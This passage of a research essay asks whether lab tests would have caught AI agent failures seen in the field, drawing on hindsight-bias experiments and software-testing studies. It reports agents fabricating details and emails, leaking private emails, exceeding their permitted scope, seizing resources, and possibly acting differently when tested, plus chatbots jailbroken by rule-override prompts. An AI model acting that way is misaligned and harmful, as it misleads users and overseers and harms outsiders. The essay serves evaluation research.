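# Would a laboratory test have caught it? Hindsight bias in judging AI agent failures found in the field

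## The claim that a laboratory test would have found the failure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as sending email, editing files, running commands and filling in web forms. Some of the best-known agent failures came to light in ordinary use, or in experiments that gave an agent a real job for days or weeks. After such a failure, people often say that an inexpensive laboratory test would have revealed it beforehand. They are surely right in some cases, but by then they already know which test to run, and their judgment may partly reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once one knows that it happened.

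A small example is the customer-service chatbot of the delivery company DPD. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, who was looking for a missing parcel, got the chatbot to write a haiku about its own uselessness. When he told it to disregard its rules, it called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. Fortune (2024) reported that DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and disabled the AI component. The blogger Arthur reviewed this case with eight others in *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug* and attributed the failure to missing tests. According to him, DPD's checks on the update included no held-out adversarial prompts (hostile inputs that developers keep back for testing), and such prompts "would have caught the rule-bypass before deployment". TechRadar's *A customer managed to get the DPD AI chatbot to swear* drew the same lesson about testing before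 release and after updates.

Arthur cites no source for what DPD did or did not test. The company's statement mentions an update and an error. His verdict therefore combines a guess about DPD's procedures with a claim about what better ones would have achieved.

Researchers make similar judgments. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) collected 52 publicly reported incidents and coded whether a layered safety harness (software that checks and limits what a model can do) would have prevented each one. The coders worked from public records of failures that had already happened.

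### Two ways of studying an agent

An open-world experiment is a long run of an AI agent on a real task, in a setting that nobody has fully specified in advance. People judge the run mainly by reading the agent's logs. In a controlled evaluation, such as a benchmark, the designers fix the task, environment and scoring beforehand so that others can repeat the test. This distinction follows *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which uses five criteria.

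| Criterion | Open-world experiment | Controlled evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Live users, services or platforms | A sandbox, sealed off from outside systems |
| Complexity and duration | Work that would take a person days or weeks | Work that would take minutes or hours |
| Number of tasks | One, or few enough for close reading | A large suite |
| Human intervention | People may clear obstacles unrelated to the ability under test | People set up the environment and then stay out |
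| Method of evaluation | In-depth reading of logs | One aggregate score over many runs |

None of the five features alone determines whether an evaluation is open-world. Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler inside a sandbox. Kapoor and colleagues still count this as open-world because it was a single long task with human help and a qualitative assessment.

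Three experiments of this kind come up repeatedly in public debate. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a "free-form experiment" in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. The AI Village gave 19 models their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat, and between April and December 2025 set them 16 open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines. The paper calls this setting a "live laboratory environment", but that label doesn't establish that the test was controlled, which is what matters here.

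A field failure is unwanted agent behaviour that someone first reports from real use or from an open-world experiment. The laboratory claim is that a controlled evaluation could have found a given field failure using few resources.

### The case for the claim

Nobody seems to have published a full defence of the laboratory claim for any of these three experiments. Simon Willison, in *Project Vend*, classed the shop as "what could possibly go wrong?" news, which hints that the trouble was foreseeable but goes no further. The columnist Marie Boran (2026), in *AI agents aren’t going rogue, they’re just bad at following instructions*, treats the failures in *Agents of Chaos* as ordinary but doesn't say that a controlled test would have found them. The organisers of the AI Village come closest, writing that their own project's spam and fabrications "could have been foreseen", though they add that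 the severity and form of any particular failure are hard to predict. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, made as strong as the evidence allows.

The argument for laboratory tests starts with cost. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The run took ten days and cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had reviewed it. Carlini's compiler cost about $20,000. By contrast, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, turned public reports of agent incidents into offline tests. They built 108 tests at $3.28 each, and 89% reproduced the reported harm.

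A controlled test can also be run again with one thing changed. Wang and colleagues paired each replication with a control that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report, such as a test suite connected to a live database. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. A single open-world run cannot support such a causal claim. The AI Village has one continuing instance of each model, with one accumulated memory. Its organisers call the results "existence proofs" and warn against generalising from them. Not every controlled test repeats its runs, though. *ClashBench* (2026), a sandboxed test of whether agents destroy other programs' work to seize computing resources, ran most combinations of case and condition only once.

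Controlled tests also make it easier to compare models. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, the researchers behind the shop tried several models in a simulated version of the business, while the real shop used only Claude.

Failures in the field can also affect people outside the experiment. Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing invented claims about charity partnerships or the popularity of a game, and dozens reached real inboxes. *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of how agents handle untrustworthy add-ons, redirects every dangerous effect to fake credentials and inert addresses, so nobody outside the test receives anything.

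Kapoor and colleagues concede most of this. They list seven limits of open-world work:

- Other groups can rarely reproduce or standardise a run.
- Variation between runs can exceed the difference between two agents.
- One success under favourable conditions says little about typical reliability.
- Judging the output takes experts and time.
- Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so reviewers may miss things.
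- Human help blurs what the agent achieved by itself.
- The internet changes, so next year's run is a different test.

They accept the loss of standardisation because they think it is part of what stops benchmarks from measuring real-world ability. Shapira and colleagues go further, arguing that agents with memory, tools and outside contacts create risks that static benchmarks cannot fully capture. They also hold that open-ended attack is a good way to find "unknown unknowns" and that one concrete counterexample is enough to prove a vulnerability. The last point is correct, and it answers the complaint about sample size unless the goal is to estimate a failure rate. The claim about benchmarks is a reason for using their method, but the experiment did not test it.

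### Four premises

The advantages of controlled tests are real, but they do not yet give the laboratory claim. A test can be cheap and repeatable and still be one that nobody would have run. For a particular failure, the claim needs four premises:

1. Appearance: the failure would have appeared under test conditions.
2. Choice: someone would have chosen that test without knowing the outcome.
3. Cost: the whole search, including the tests that found nothing, would have been cheap.
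4. Response: someone would have noticed the result and acted on it.

The claim holds only if all four premises are true, and any one of them can be false even if the other three are true. A critic who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole claim about a 41% chance (0.8⁴).

A failure seen in the field may not appear in a laboratory test. During a contest to sell merchandise, the AI Village's Gemini 2.5 agent recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and came to treat its next misclick as another bug in the system. The organisers do not know whether a fresh copy of the model would have done the same. If the behaviour grew out of the accumulated memory, a test on a fresh copy would have missed it, even if a tester had thought to check how agents explain their own misclicks, run the test for a few dollars and read the results carefully.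 Sandboxes also leave out organisational policies, human approval paths and the economic costs of a production system, as the limitations section of *ClashBench* notes. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

The App Store run shows how the choice of what to test can miss a failure. Apple's review form asked for a phone number, and the agent invented one instead of asking the team. The researchers had rehearsed twice, but they stopped both times before Apple's submission process to avoid burdening its reviewers, so neither rehearsal reached the form. A mock form would have been easy to build if someone had thought of it. The AI Village had already reported many cases of agents fabricating information, but knowing this in general would not easily have led someone to test one particular field on one form.

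*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) quantifies the same gap. The developers of a working agent system reviewed 15 of its incidents and asked whether their automated audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught it. The audit would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. For 80% of the misses, it had no category for the failure. The guards the team added afterwards had an 87% success rate at blocking repeats. This was one team grading its own rules for one system, so the study does not show what an imaginative outsider would have tried.

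Cost is the easiest premise to misjudge, because people later see only the final test and not the search that led to it. In *Agents of Chaos*, a non-owner got an agent to disclose private emails in a short exchange of messages, which would cost almost nothing to repeat. But finding the eleven failures described in the paper took twenty researchers two weeks, and some of their attempts did not work. Even if a developer's list of a thousand candidate tests includes the right one, building the list at $3.28 per test costs $3,280, more than three times the App Store experiment's bill, before anyone runs a test. Rare failures add to the cost because a tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. In fairness to the critic, a long list may turn up many failures, and only part of its cost belongs to any one of them.

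The invented phone number also shows how response can fail. Apple approved the app, so a test scored on whether the app was published would have recorded a success. The researchers checked on the agent every day and kept full logs, but found the number only in a later review. Developers can also be slow to detect failures. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes an Australian case in which an agent acted outside its permitted scope on 18 June and the developer detected it on 11 August, almost eight weeks later.

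By these standards, Arthur's verdict on DPD is fairly sound, more so than the evidence he gives for it. A month earlier, as he recounts, a customer had told a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with everything and got it to "sell" him a $76,000 truck for a dollar. So anyone testing a retail chatbot in January 2024 had a publicly known reason to try prompts that override its rules, and trying a few dozen with each update would have taken little effort. It is less certain that the failure would have appeared in a test, because DPD did not say what the error was, and a fault confined to the live system might not have shown up in a test copy. It is also unclear whether DPD would have held the update back. The case favours the critic, too, because a chatbot that breaks its rules within one conversation is much easier to test than an agent that goes wrong in its second week of work.

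### What turns on the answer

Whether the laboratory claim is usually true affects how to divide effort between controlled tests and open-world experiments. In the longer essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues describe "a genuine tradeoff" between building better benchmarks and investing in open-world experiments, though they also call the two complementary, since a messy run can show which benchmark to build next. If the claim is usually true, most of the money should go to controlled tests, and experiments in which agents bother strangers are hard to justify. If it is usually false, the remedy depends on which premise is false. If failures do not appear in sandboxes, test environments need to be more realistic. If nobody would have chosen to run the test, open-world work is useful as a source of ideas for tests. And if developers overlook results they already have, they need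 more people reading logs, and another experiment of either kind will not help much.

Almost everyone in this argument has a stake in the answer. People who run open-world experiments gain when their findings look new, because novelty brings attention and funding for the next run. Developers gain when a failure looks unforeseeable, because it is easier to excuse a company for something nobody could have expected. Anthropic has both interests in Project Vend, because it co-organised the experiment and developed the model. People who sell or design tests gain when failures look preventable. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of public reports meant to inform better tests, discloses that its team's employer sells agent-security products and calls this a conflict of interest in deciding what to collect and how to code it. These interests don't make anyone wrong about a particular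 failure, but they are a reason to give little weight to the words "novel" and "obvious" when no dated evidence supports them.

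## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of what was foreseeable

A critic who knows how an agent failed can't go back to not knowing, so questioning that critic about the failure won't show how much the knowledge affects their judgment. Psychologists instead compare groups of people by giving everyone the same description of a situation, telling only some of them how it ended, and asking everyone how likely that ending was. Those who were told are the hindsight group, and the rest are the foresight group. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, a consistent difference between the average estimates must come from knowing the ending.

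In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) call this the hypothetical design, because the hindsight group has to answer as if it did not know the outcome. In another method, the memory design, people estimate the chance of an event beforehand and later try to recall their estimate. Critics of agent failures have seldom written down an estimate in advance, so the hypothetical design fits their situation better.

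### Fischhoff's experiments

The classic study is Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Fischhoff gave 367 students at two Israeli universities passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know, each followed by four possible endings. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The others concerned a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy.

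For each passage he divided the students at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read it with an extra sentence stating how the event had ended, and each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four received a false one. Everyone then divided 100% among the four endings, going by the information in the passage. These are the average estimates for the war from one set of 100 students:

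| Ending | Group told no ending | Group told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six such tests, with 24 reported endings in total. For all 24, people who had read the ending gave it a higher average probability than the foresight group did. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Measured in odds, the increase was larger for endings that the foresight group had thought less likely. Only 2.1% of the people who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%, so someone can show this bias and still sound moderate.

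Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The students rated the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. One group of Hebrew-speaking students gave the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" an average rating of 4.28 when they knew no ending, 5.78 when they believed the British had won, and 4.11 when they believed the Gurkhas had. People reading an agent's logs are susceptible to the same effect. In the App Store run described earlier, Apple's request for a phone number was one small step in a ten-day job. It stands out now because the agent made up the answer.

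These results don't prove an error, since an ending might teach people something about how such wars go. Fischhoff therefore gave 80 other students a passage with an ending and told them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The average rise was still 9.2 points. Learning can't explain this, as the figures for Mrs Dewar, one of the therapy patients, show. Four groups each read a different ending to her case and tried to ignore it. They gave their own endings probabilities of 36.4%, 28.8%, 34.9% and 52.8%. If they had judged as they would have without knowing the ending, these would have added up to roughly 100%, but the total was 153%.

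In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not known the ending, had answered. For a given ending, the guesses of students who knew it averaged 8.7 points higher than the guesses of those who did not. This experiment comes closest to the claim that a laboratory test would have caught a failure, which is usually a judgment about what someone else should have foreseen.

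### Research results, precautions and inventions

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, studied how people judge the results of scientific research, which is closer to an experiment on an AI agent than a war in Nepal is. They had in mind observers who say a study's results were so predictable that the study was unnecessary. Critics say almost exactly this about open-world experiments.

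*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which participants read how various experiments had been designed. The hindsight group then saw the actual results, while the foresight group considered the same results as possibilities. The hindsight group found the results less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment. Because both groups judged the same results, it is hard to attribute the difference to something the hindsight group had learned from the data.

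*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first of these experiments with 608 people. FORRT, which keeps an online atlas of replications, records an average effect of d = 0.40. The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that the average hindsight answer lies beyond about 66% of foresight answers, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

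Munnich and colleagues found much less hindsight bias in their own experiments. They asked 112 paid online workers and 166 psychology students about four published studies, and compared people who knew the result, people who knew both the result and an explanation, and people who knew neither. Only one of eight comparisons of surprise showed a statistically significant difference, and only one of eight comparisons of how likely the result was to recur. Just before giving a rating, everyone had to explain how each study could have come out differently, and the researchers suggest this may have removed the bias. Another possible reason is that the people who knew neither had to explain why the real result might occur, without knowing it was real, which could have made it seem more likely to them too.

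An experiment by Daphna Baratz shows that people can call a result predictable even when it is false. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, she showed students either a true research finding or its opposite. For instance, some read that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times, and others read that they spend a smaller share. Both groups rated the version they saw as something they "would have predicted".

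People who make the laboratory claim are judging that someone should have run a test as a precaution, not only that the outcome was likely. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, ran an experiment on this kind of judgment, using a city that could pay for protection against flood damage to a riverside property. The foresight group reviewed the evidence at an administrative hearing, before any flood, and decided whether the city should take the precaution. The hindsight group reviewed parallel evidence at a trial, after the damage, and decided whether the city should have taken it. Both groups watched a slide show in which experts gave the same testimony, according to Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023).

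A 2023 article from Temple Law School reports that 24% of people judging before the accident thought the city should hire tenders for the winter as a precaution, compared with 56.9% of those judging after it. The group judging afterward also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood.

That is a difference of about 33 percentage points, three times the average rise in Fischhoff's first experiment. A small increase in the estimated risk can reverse many yes-or-no verdicts if many people think a flood is only slightly too unlikely to justify the expense. Many decisions about testing probably have this form, because a developer has to decide whether one more test is worth its cost. Besides outcome knowledge, the trial condition also had an injured party who wanted compensation, and some people may have blamed the city out of sympathy. The higher flood estimates suggest that sympathy was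 not the whole explanation.

Patent law raises a similar problem, because an invention must not have been obvious to people working in its field, but judges and jurors decide whether it was after they have seen it. Gregory Mandel has run experiments on whether an invention seems obvious once people have seen it, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the work since Fischhoff's paper, lists patent evaluation among the practical problems in which other disciplines have found the bias. Judging whether an invention was obvious is much like judging whether a tester would have thought of a particular test, since in both cases the idea may have been easy to carry out but hard to come up with.

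### How large the effect is

Hindsight bias is among the most studied errors of judgment. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on it, covering medical diagnosis, auditing, elections, sport and law. The size of the bias is much less settled, even for Fischhoff's original materials. Chen and colleagues also ran a 890-participant repeat of his second experiment, in which people try to ignore the outcome. FORRT gives the average effect as d = 0.60, which means the average hindsight answer is higher than about 73% of foresight answers.

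Seda and colleagues (2025) then repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the two kinds of judgment. They had preregistered the study by filing a dated public record of their plan before examining the results. Outside the main test, they pooled all their comparisons and got a d of 0.12. FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto (2024), but its title and finding are so similar to those of Seda and colleagues that the two may report the same data.

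The failed replication in Brazil is a good reason not to apply any single effect size to a new subject, but a weaker reason to doubt that the bias exists, since it has appeared in many other tasks. None of the experiments described here tested judgments about AI agents, so we can only guess how strongly the bias affects judgments of agent failures. The replications alone are consistent with anything from a slight effect to a considerable one.

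Critics also cannot safely assume that expertise protects them from hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs cite two meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found that experts showed less hindsight bias. Guilbault and colleagues (2004), who had more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and the bias. An experienced AI researcher may well make better forecasts than a layperson, but forecasting is a separate skill from remembering how uncertain the outcome looked beforehand.

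### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering an earlier judgment, such as believing one gave an event a higher chance than one did. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen. Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it. The components overlap, and Roese and Vohs acknowledge that experimental evidence for separating them is still limited.

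In 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

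The laboratory claim mainly involves foreseeability, because anyone who makes it is saying that a competent tester would have thought of the right test. Roese and Vohs define foreseeability as a belief about one's own ability to predict, whereas a critic is judging the developer's. But people in Fischhoff's third experiment seemed to work out what others would have thought by imagining what they would have thought themselves, so an error about oneself easily becomes an error about other people. Inevitability also matters, because if a failure seems bound to have happened, it is natural to assume that it would have appeared in a sandbox too, which is the premise of appearance. Memory distortion is relevant when a critic says that researchers have known about a problem for years. This is the easiest of the three to check, because one can look for a dated statement to that effect.

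A good causal explanation makes an outcome seem more inevitable. Roese and Vohs report that people show more hindsight bias when an outcome has a straightforward explanation, and that even a surprising outcome can produce the bias once people find an explanation for it. Incident reports are written to supply such explanations. In the App Store case, each step towards the invented phone number follows so easily from the one before that a reader may forget the agent could have stopped to ask.

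People's motives can also push their judgments in opposite directions. After a bad outcome, people showed less hindsight bias in some studies and more in others. Roese and Vohs think the difference may depend on how much control a person had. People who were in charge tend to say they could never have seen the problem coming, which relieves them of blame, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen, which makes them look perceptive. If this is right, a developer's claim that a failure was unforeseeable needs as much checking as a critic's claim that it was obvious.

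### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect". *I knew it all along* describes an experiment that Fischhoff published in 1977, in which the bias persisted even after he had explained it to participants and told them to avoid it. In one version of Kamin and Rachlinski's trial, the judge cautioned jurors that it is hard to estimate the likelihood of an event that has already happened, but they still gave significantly higher estimates of the chance of a flood than the foresight group did. Critics who begin by acknowledging the bias have therefore done little to remove it.

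Asking people to explain how things could have turned out otherwise works better. Slovic and Fischhoff found that this reduced hindsight bias in judgments of research results but did not eliminate it. Roese and Vohs describe a similar result with physicians who considered several possible diagnoses for a patient and then learned which was correct. Those who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the others, but they still showed some.

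The exercise can backfire if people have to come up with too many alternatives. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanna and others that again used the British–Gurkha war. People who had to produce two thoughts about a different ending came to see that ending as more likely, while those who had to produce ten came to see it as less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the ending was implausible. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend stopping at two or three alternatives. For an agent failure, that could mean naming two or three other things that might have gone wrong in the same run and giving a reason for each. A critic who finds this easy learns that the test that now looks obvious was one of several candidates.

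### When a higher estimate is justified

A critic's claim that a laboratory test would have caught the failure shouldn't be dismissed just because the critic knows the outcome. The experiments measure averages, so they can't show whether a particular critic is biased. In Fischhoff's first experiment, slightly over 70% of the people who knew an ending gave it a higher probability than the foresight group's average, and the rest did not. Even a biased critic can be right, because hindsight bias makes a confident opinion weaker evidence but doesn't affect whether a given test would have worked.

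Some change of mind after an outcome is also correct. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four earlier wars just like the British–Gurkha one, two of which the Gurkhas won. After learning of another Gurkha victory, the judge can properly raise the probability from 50% to 60%, because the count is now three wins in five. If the judge says 80%, the extra 20 points need some other support. The bias is the part of the change that the evidence doesn't justify, so measuring it requires knowing what the evidence was.

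Roese and Vohs argue that whether people should use new knowledge depends on the purpose. Suppose a physician finds nothing on an X-ray, and a later X-ray shows a tumour. Doctors should use the later image to decide on treatment, but not to conclude that the first physician ought to have seen the tumour, because that physician had only the earlier image.

The same distinction divides the laboratory claim, because an outcome is good evidence for one part of it and poor evidence for another. Take an invented example. Before the App Store run, a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a general tendency to make up details when a form demands them. With the tendency, the tester expects an invented detail in half of such runs, and without it in 2%. Then the agent invents a phone number. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the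 chance that the tendency exists becomes

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74.

On these assumptions, the increase from 10% to 74% is large but fully justified. The tester now has good reason to think that a mock form would have exposed the behaviour. But the phone number is hardly any evidence about whether someone planning the run would have chosen to build a mock form over the other things they could have tested. That depends on what people knew and worried about at the time. A critic may look for older warnings because of the failure, and any they find do count, as the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot does in the DPD case, but their weight comes from their dates.

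A person can learn properly and show hindsight bias at the same time. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Groß and others in which people estimated values for a set of objects and then learned the true values of other objects of the same kind. Their estimates for new objects improved, but they also remembered their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. Someone who studies agent failures closely may likewise get better at predicting new failures while getting worse at judging how predictable past ones were.

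## Reproducing a failure afterwards and finding it beforehand

A failure is reproducible if someone who knows what to look for can make it happen again in a test. It is findable if someone who does not yet know what to look for would probably discover it with a stated amount of effort. A tester could probably reproduce the invented phone number from the App Store run with a mock form. It is harder to say whether it was findable, because before the run a tester also had reason to worry about the app's code, the agent's handling of passwords, its spending and every other question on Apple's form.

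Successfully reproducing a failure supports the claim that a laboratory test could have shown it, but is little evidence that testers would have chosen to run that test beforehand. It also makes the cost of finding the failure look too low. Wang and colleagues started from public reports of what had gone wrong, so their figure of $3.28 per test leaves out the cost of searching for the right test.

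### What a search costs

Suppose that a failure occurs in a proportion p of the runs of some test, and that one run does not affect the next. The chance that a single run passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5%, then 50 runs of the right test reveal the failure 92% of the time.

A hypothetical developer can think of 2,000 scenarios in which an agent might misbehave, but can test only 100 of them, with 50 runs each. The failure occurs in 5% of runs of any scenario that triggers it and never in the others.

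| Scenarios that trigger the failure | How the developer picks 100 scenarios | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Includes the right one, because the failure is already known | 92% |
| 1 | At random from all 2,000 | 4.6% |
| 1 | At random from the experts' first 200, which include it | 46% |
| 40 | At random from all 2,000 | 85% |

If only one scenario triggers the failure and the developer tests 100 at random, there is a 5% chance of including that scenario. The failure then has a 92% chance of appearing, so the overall chance of finding it is 4.6%. If experts would have ranked that scenario among their first 200, the chance of including it rises to 50%. If 40 scenarios trigger the failure, a random 100 includes two of them on average, and the developer needs to see the failure in only one.

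The failure is equally easy to reproduce in every row. A critic who runs the right test afterwards confirms the 92% but does not learn which of the other rows describes the developer's position beforehand.

Finding a failure beforehand can take far more runs than reproducing it afterwards. If the developer kept going through all 2,000 scenarios in random order, the single trigger would come up after about 1,000 scenarios on average, or 50,000 runs, while someone repeating the known failure needs 50.

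A sensible developer might spread the same 5,000 runs over more scenarios. Running 1,000 random scenarios five times each raises the chance of finding the failure to 11% with one trigger and to over 99% with 40. This works only if new scenarios cost little to set up. For an agent, a scenario may need a mock website, fake accounts and a believable inbox, and building these can easily cost more than the runs.

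Whether a laboratory test would have caught the failure depends on how many scenarios would have triggered it and how well testers would have ranked them. Experiments can still measure the number of triggers after the event. A tester would keep the suspected hazard and change the rest of the scenario, whereas Wang and colleagues' controls removed only the hazard. In the App Store case, that could mean trying other forms, other required details and shorter jobs. If the agent made up details in most of these variations, many different tests would have exposed the habit, and the critic's case would be strong.

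The ranking is much harder to recover once experts have heard about the failure, and hindsight bias can do the most damage here. A critic who moves the right scenario from somewhere among the 2,000 to somewhere in the first 200 makes finding it ten times as likely, perhaps without noticing.

### Evidence from ordinary software

Software engineers have long had the same argument about bugs that users find after release. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) took the critic's side in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers.

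Most of these failures were easy to reproduce. A unit test, a short automated check of one part of a program, could reproduce 77% of them. The systems typically run on large clusters, but 98% of the failures needed no more than three machines to reproduce, and 90% needed no more than three input events, such as starting a service or writing to a file.

But a tester without the bug report would have had trouble finding the right events. In 77% of cases, the failure required more than one event, and in 88% of those the order mattered. Some events also had to meet a particular condition, such as a write to one specific block of data. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting space of possible tests "immensely large". They also found that 38% of failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. The projects already used unit tests, automatic bug finders and tools that inject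 errors. The sample consists only of failures that this testing missed, so we can't tell from it how many others the testing prevented.

The title's claim is about a smaller group, the 48 failures that cut off all or most users or lost most of their data. Faulty handling of a non-fatal error that the software had already signalled led to 92% of them. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple testing or code review could easily have detected 58%:

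- In 35%, the error-handling code contained a trivial mistake. It did nothing beyond recording the error, shut down the whole cluster when it need not have, or contained a programmer's note such as "TODO". One of these unfinished handlers took down a cluster of 4,000 machines.
- In another 23%, the code was so wrong that any test that reached the faulty lines would have exposed it.

These criteria are fairly objective, but the researchers chose them after studying the failures, so the 58% alone would be another judgment made in hindsight. They also wrote a program called Aspirator, which flags every error handler in a system's code that fits one of the three trivial patterns. It would have caught 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java, but this is weak evidence because the patterns came from those same failures.

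The better evidence comes from code in which nobody yet knew of a failure. Yuan and colleagues ran Aspirator on the latest stable versions of nine systems. It took less than 15 seconds per system on a laptop and found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, but also raised 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17.

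This shows that a test that needs few resources can find unknown problems, which is what the critic needs to show. It worked partly because a computer could check all 36,745 error handlers in the nine systems, whereas the developer in the invented example could check only 5% of the list. No complete list of places to look exists for an agent working on the open internet. Aspirator also resembles an incident-derived evaluation, a test built from a failure that someone has already observed. It shows that old failures can help people find new ones of the same kind, but not that anyone could have found the first. The 121 bugs are faults in code, and many of them may never have harmed a user.

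Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, reached a conclusion closer to the developer's side. They studied 119 bug reports from users of three Eclipse plugins (add-ons for a programming tool), the office software OpenOffice and the web publishing system Nuxeo, and asked why testing before release had missed each fault. They attributed 30% of the faults to bad testing and called the other 70% (83 faults) "field-intrinsic", meaning inherently hard to detect before release.

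The most common reason was that inputs, settings and surroundings can combine in too many ways to test them all. Other faults depended on undocumented conditions. Something in the user's environment, such as a file, a plugin or the operating system, contributed to 78% of the 83 faults.

One OpenOffice bug shows how a failure can be easy to reproduce but hard to find. When a user changed text in Verdana to bold italics, any words in brackets disappeared. Anyone who has read the bug report can reproduce this in seconds, but a tester who hasn't would need to try that font, that style and brackets together. Gazzola and colleagues could work out the steps for 70 of the 83 faults, and 54 of those 70 took three steps or fewer. They counted from the point where the failure became possible, for instance with the right file already available, so the figures exclude the work needed to reach that point.

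Their 70% is also a judgment made after the fact. Hindsight bias would tend to lower it, by making faults look easier to catch than they were. But the researchers were arguing for more testing in the field, and their category includes faults that are only difficult to find, such as a plugin that failed on folders whose names end in a space. They counted this as an unknown condition because the specification didn't mention it, but an experienced tester might well try a stray space. Two researchers classified the reports independently and the whole team discussed disagreements, but nobody gave the software to testers who had not seen the reports.

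The 58% and the 70% are compatible because they describe different sets of failures. The 58% amounts to about 28 of the 198 failures sampled, and Yuan and colleagues made no such estimate for the 150 less severe ones. Gazzola and colleagues looked at bugs of all kinds in desktop and web programs. Together, the studies suggest that the claim that a laboratory test would have caught a failure is most plausible when many failures share a simple pattern and testers can search everywhere it might occur, and much less plausible when a failure needs an unusual combination of circumstances. Agents that work with strangers' messages, live websites and their own accumulated notes seem closer to the programs Gazzola and colleagues studied, though neither study included an AI agent.

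### Whether the failure would have appeared in a test

Only two of the 83 field-intrinsic faults depended on conditions that nobody could have created before release. In one, a plugin ignored code that used a feature of Java 8, which did not exist when the developers wrote the plugin. When the claim that a laboratory test would have caught a failure is wrong for software like this, the reason is rarely that the failure could not have appeared in the laboratory. With AI agents, there are more ways for that to be the reason.

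One difference between a laboratory test and field use is the length of the run. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of inventing a fact at each step of its work. A 20-step test will show this about 2% of the time, and a 5,000-step job about 99% of the time. If the chance is the same at every step, a tester can get the same 99% chance of seeing the failure by running the short test 250 times. But if the chance grows as the agent fills its memory or loses track of its instructions, short tests may never reveal the problem, however often they are run.

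There is some evidence that it grows. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about failures that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed, notes that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs.

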